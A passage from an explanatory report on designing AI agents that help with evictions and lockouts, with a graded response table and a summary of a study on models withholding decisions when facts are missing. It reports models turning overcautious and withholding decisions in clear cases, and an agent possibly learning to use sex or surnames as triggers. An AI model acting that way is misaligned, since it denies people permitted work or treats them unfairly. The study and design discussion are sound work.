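| A binding order against the act | Stop and show the order to the user | The order has ended, or a judge has allowed the act |
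| A suit or notice that disputes the user's right to act | Pause briefly and ask a person to review it | A judge has refused to halt the act, or nobody has asked for a halt in time |
| No signal, but thin records or a risk of permanent loss | Ask the occupant and check the user's own files | The answers show no dispute |
| No signal, good records and a reversible step | Help, and report the limits of the search | At once |

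The first row follows from the duty to obey court orders. The other rows are analysis, and nobody appears to have tested this grading on property claims. The closest published design is the legal interlock by Blycha and colleagues, which also has an escalation step. The medical thresholds support having a middle response, but a doctor's test produces new information about the patient, while asking a manager to approve the lockout produces none unless the manager has to look something up.

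The person who reviews a suit should therefore answer a specific question, such as whether the title court has ruled on the woman's request for an injunction. If possible, that person should not earn a bonus for fast evictions.

Developers also have to be careful about what triggers the agent's extra enquiries. Lawfare's proceedings warn that a model could learn to use someone's sex as a clue to whether a request is illegal, and refuse a man's request it would accept from a woman. An agent that estimated p for each occupant could likewise learn that people with certain surnames rarely sue, and stop phoning them. This might break discrimination law even if nobody intended it. A safer trigger would be the type of enforcement and the quality of the county's records, which are the same for everyone facing the same step in the same county.

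### Can a model tell when it needs more facts?

A graded response works only if the agent notices what it does not know. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on claims for unemployment benefits. They worked with Colorado's labour department and used its staff training materials to write cases in which the claimant was clearly eligible, was clearly ineligible, or could not be judged without more facts.

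Researchers gave four leading AI platforms the relevant statutes and official guidance. When facts were missing, the platforms correctly held off on deciding only 15 percent of the time on average. In one example, a worker had lost his job for using a drug at work, and the law set five requirements. When the researchers removed the information about one requirement, standard models still decided whether he was eligible.

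More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to hold off when facts were missing, made the models so cautious that they withheld decisions even in clear cases. An agent told only to "pause if unsure" may likewise delay ordinary evictions.

A checklist worked better. Afane and colleagues had the system list what the law required, compare each requirement with the facts, and name any gaps before it decided. The system got 89 percent of all the cases right. For a lockout, the list could include a judgment for possession, the names of everyone living in the house, proof that the tenant received the court papers, and a search that morning for stays. If the proof of service was missing, the agent would ask for it instead of issuing a general warning.

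The result may not fully apply to evictions. Colorado had already written a guide to the facts that matter in each kind of benefit claim, but a developer would need a similar guide to every state's eviction law. The test also gave the models a written account of each case, so it did not measure whether an agent would search the right docket or resist pressure from a manager in a hurry.

Naming the gap should also help the person who reviews the case. Afane and colleagues cite research showing that people can catch a system's mistakes only if it makes its uncertainty clear. A manager who reads "possible legal issue, continue?" will probably click yes, but one who reads that the court papers went to 14 Elm Street, while the lockout is at 41 Elm Street, can check the address before the locksmith sets out.
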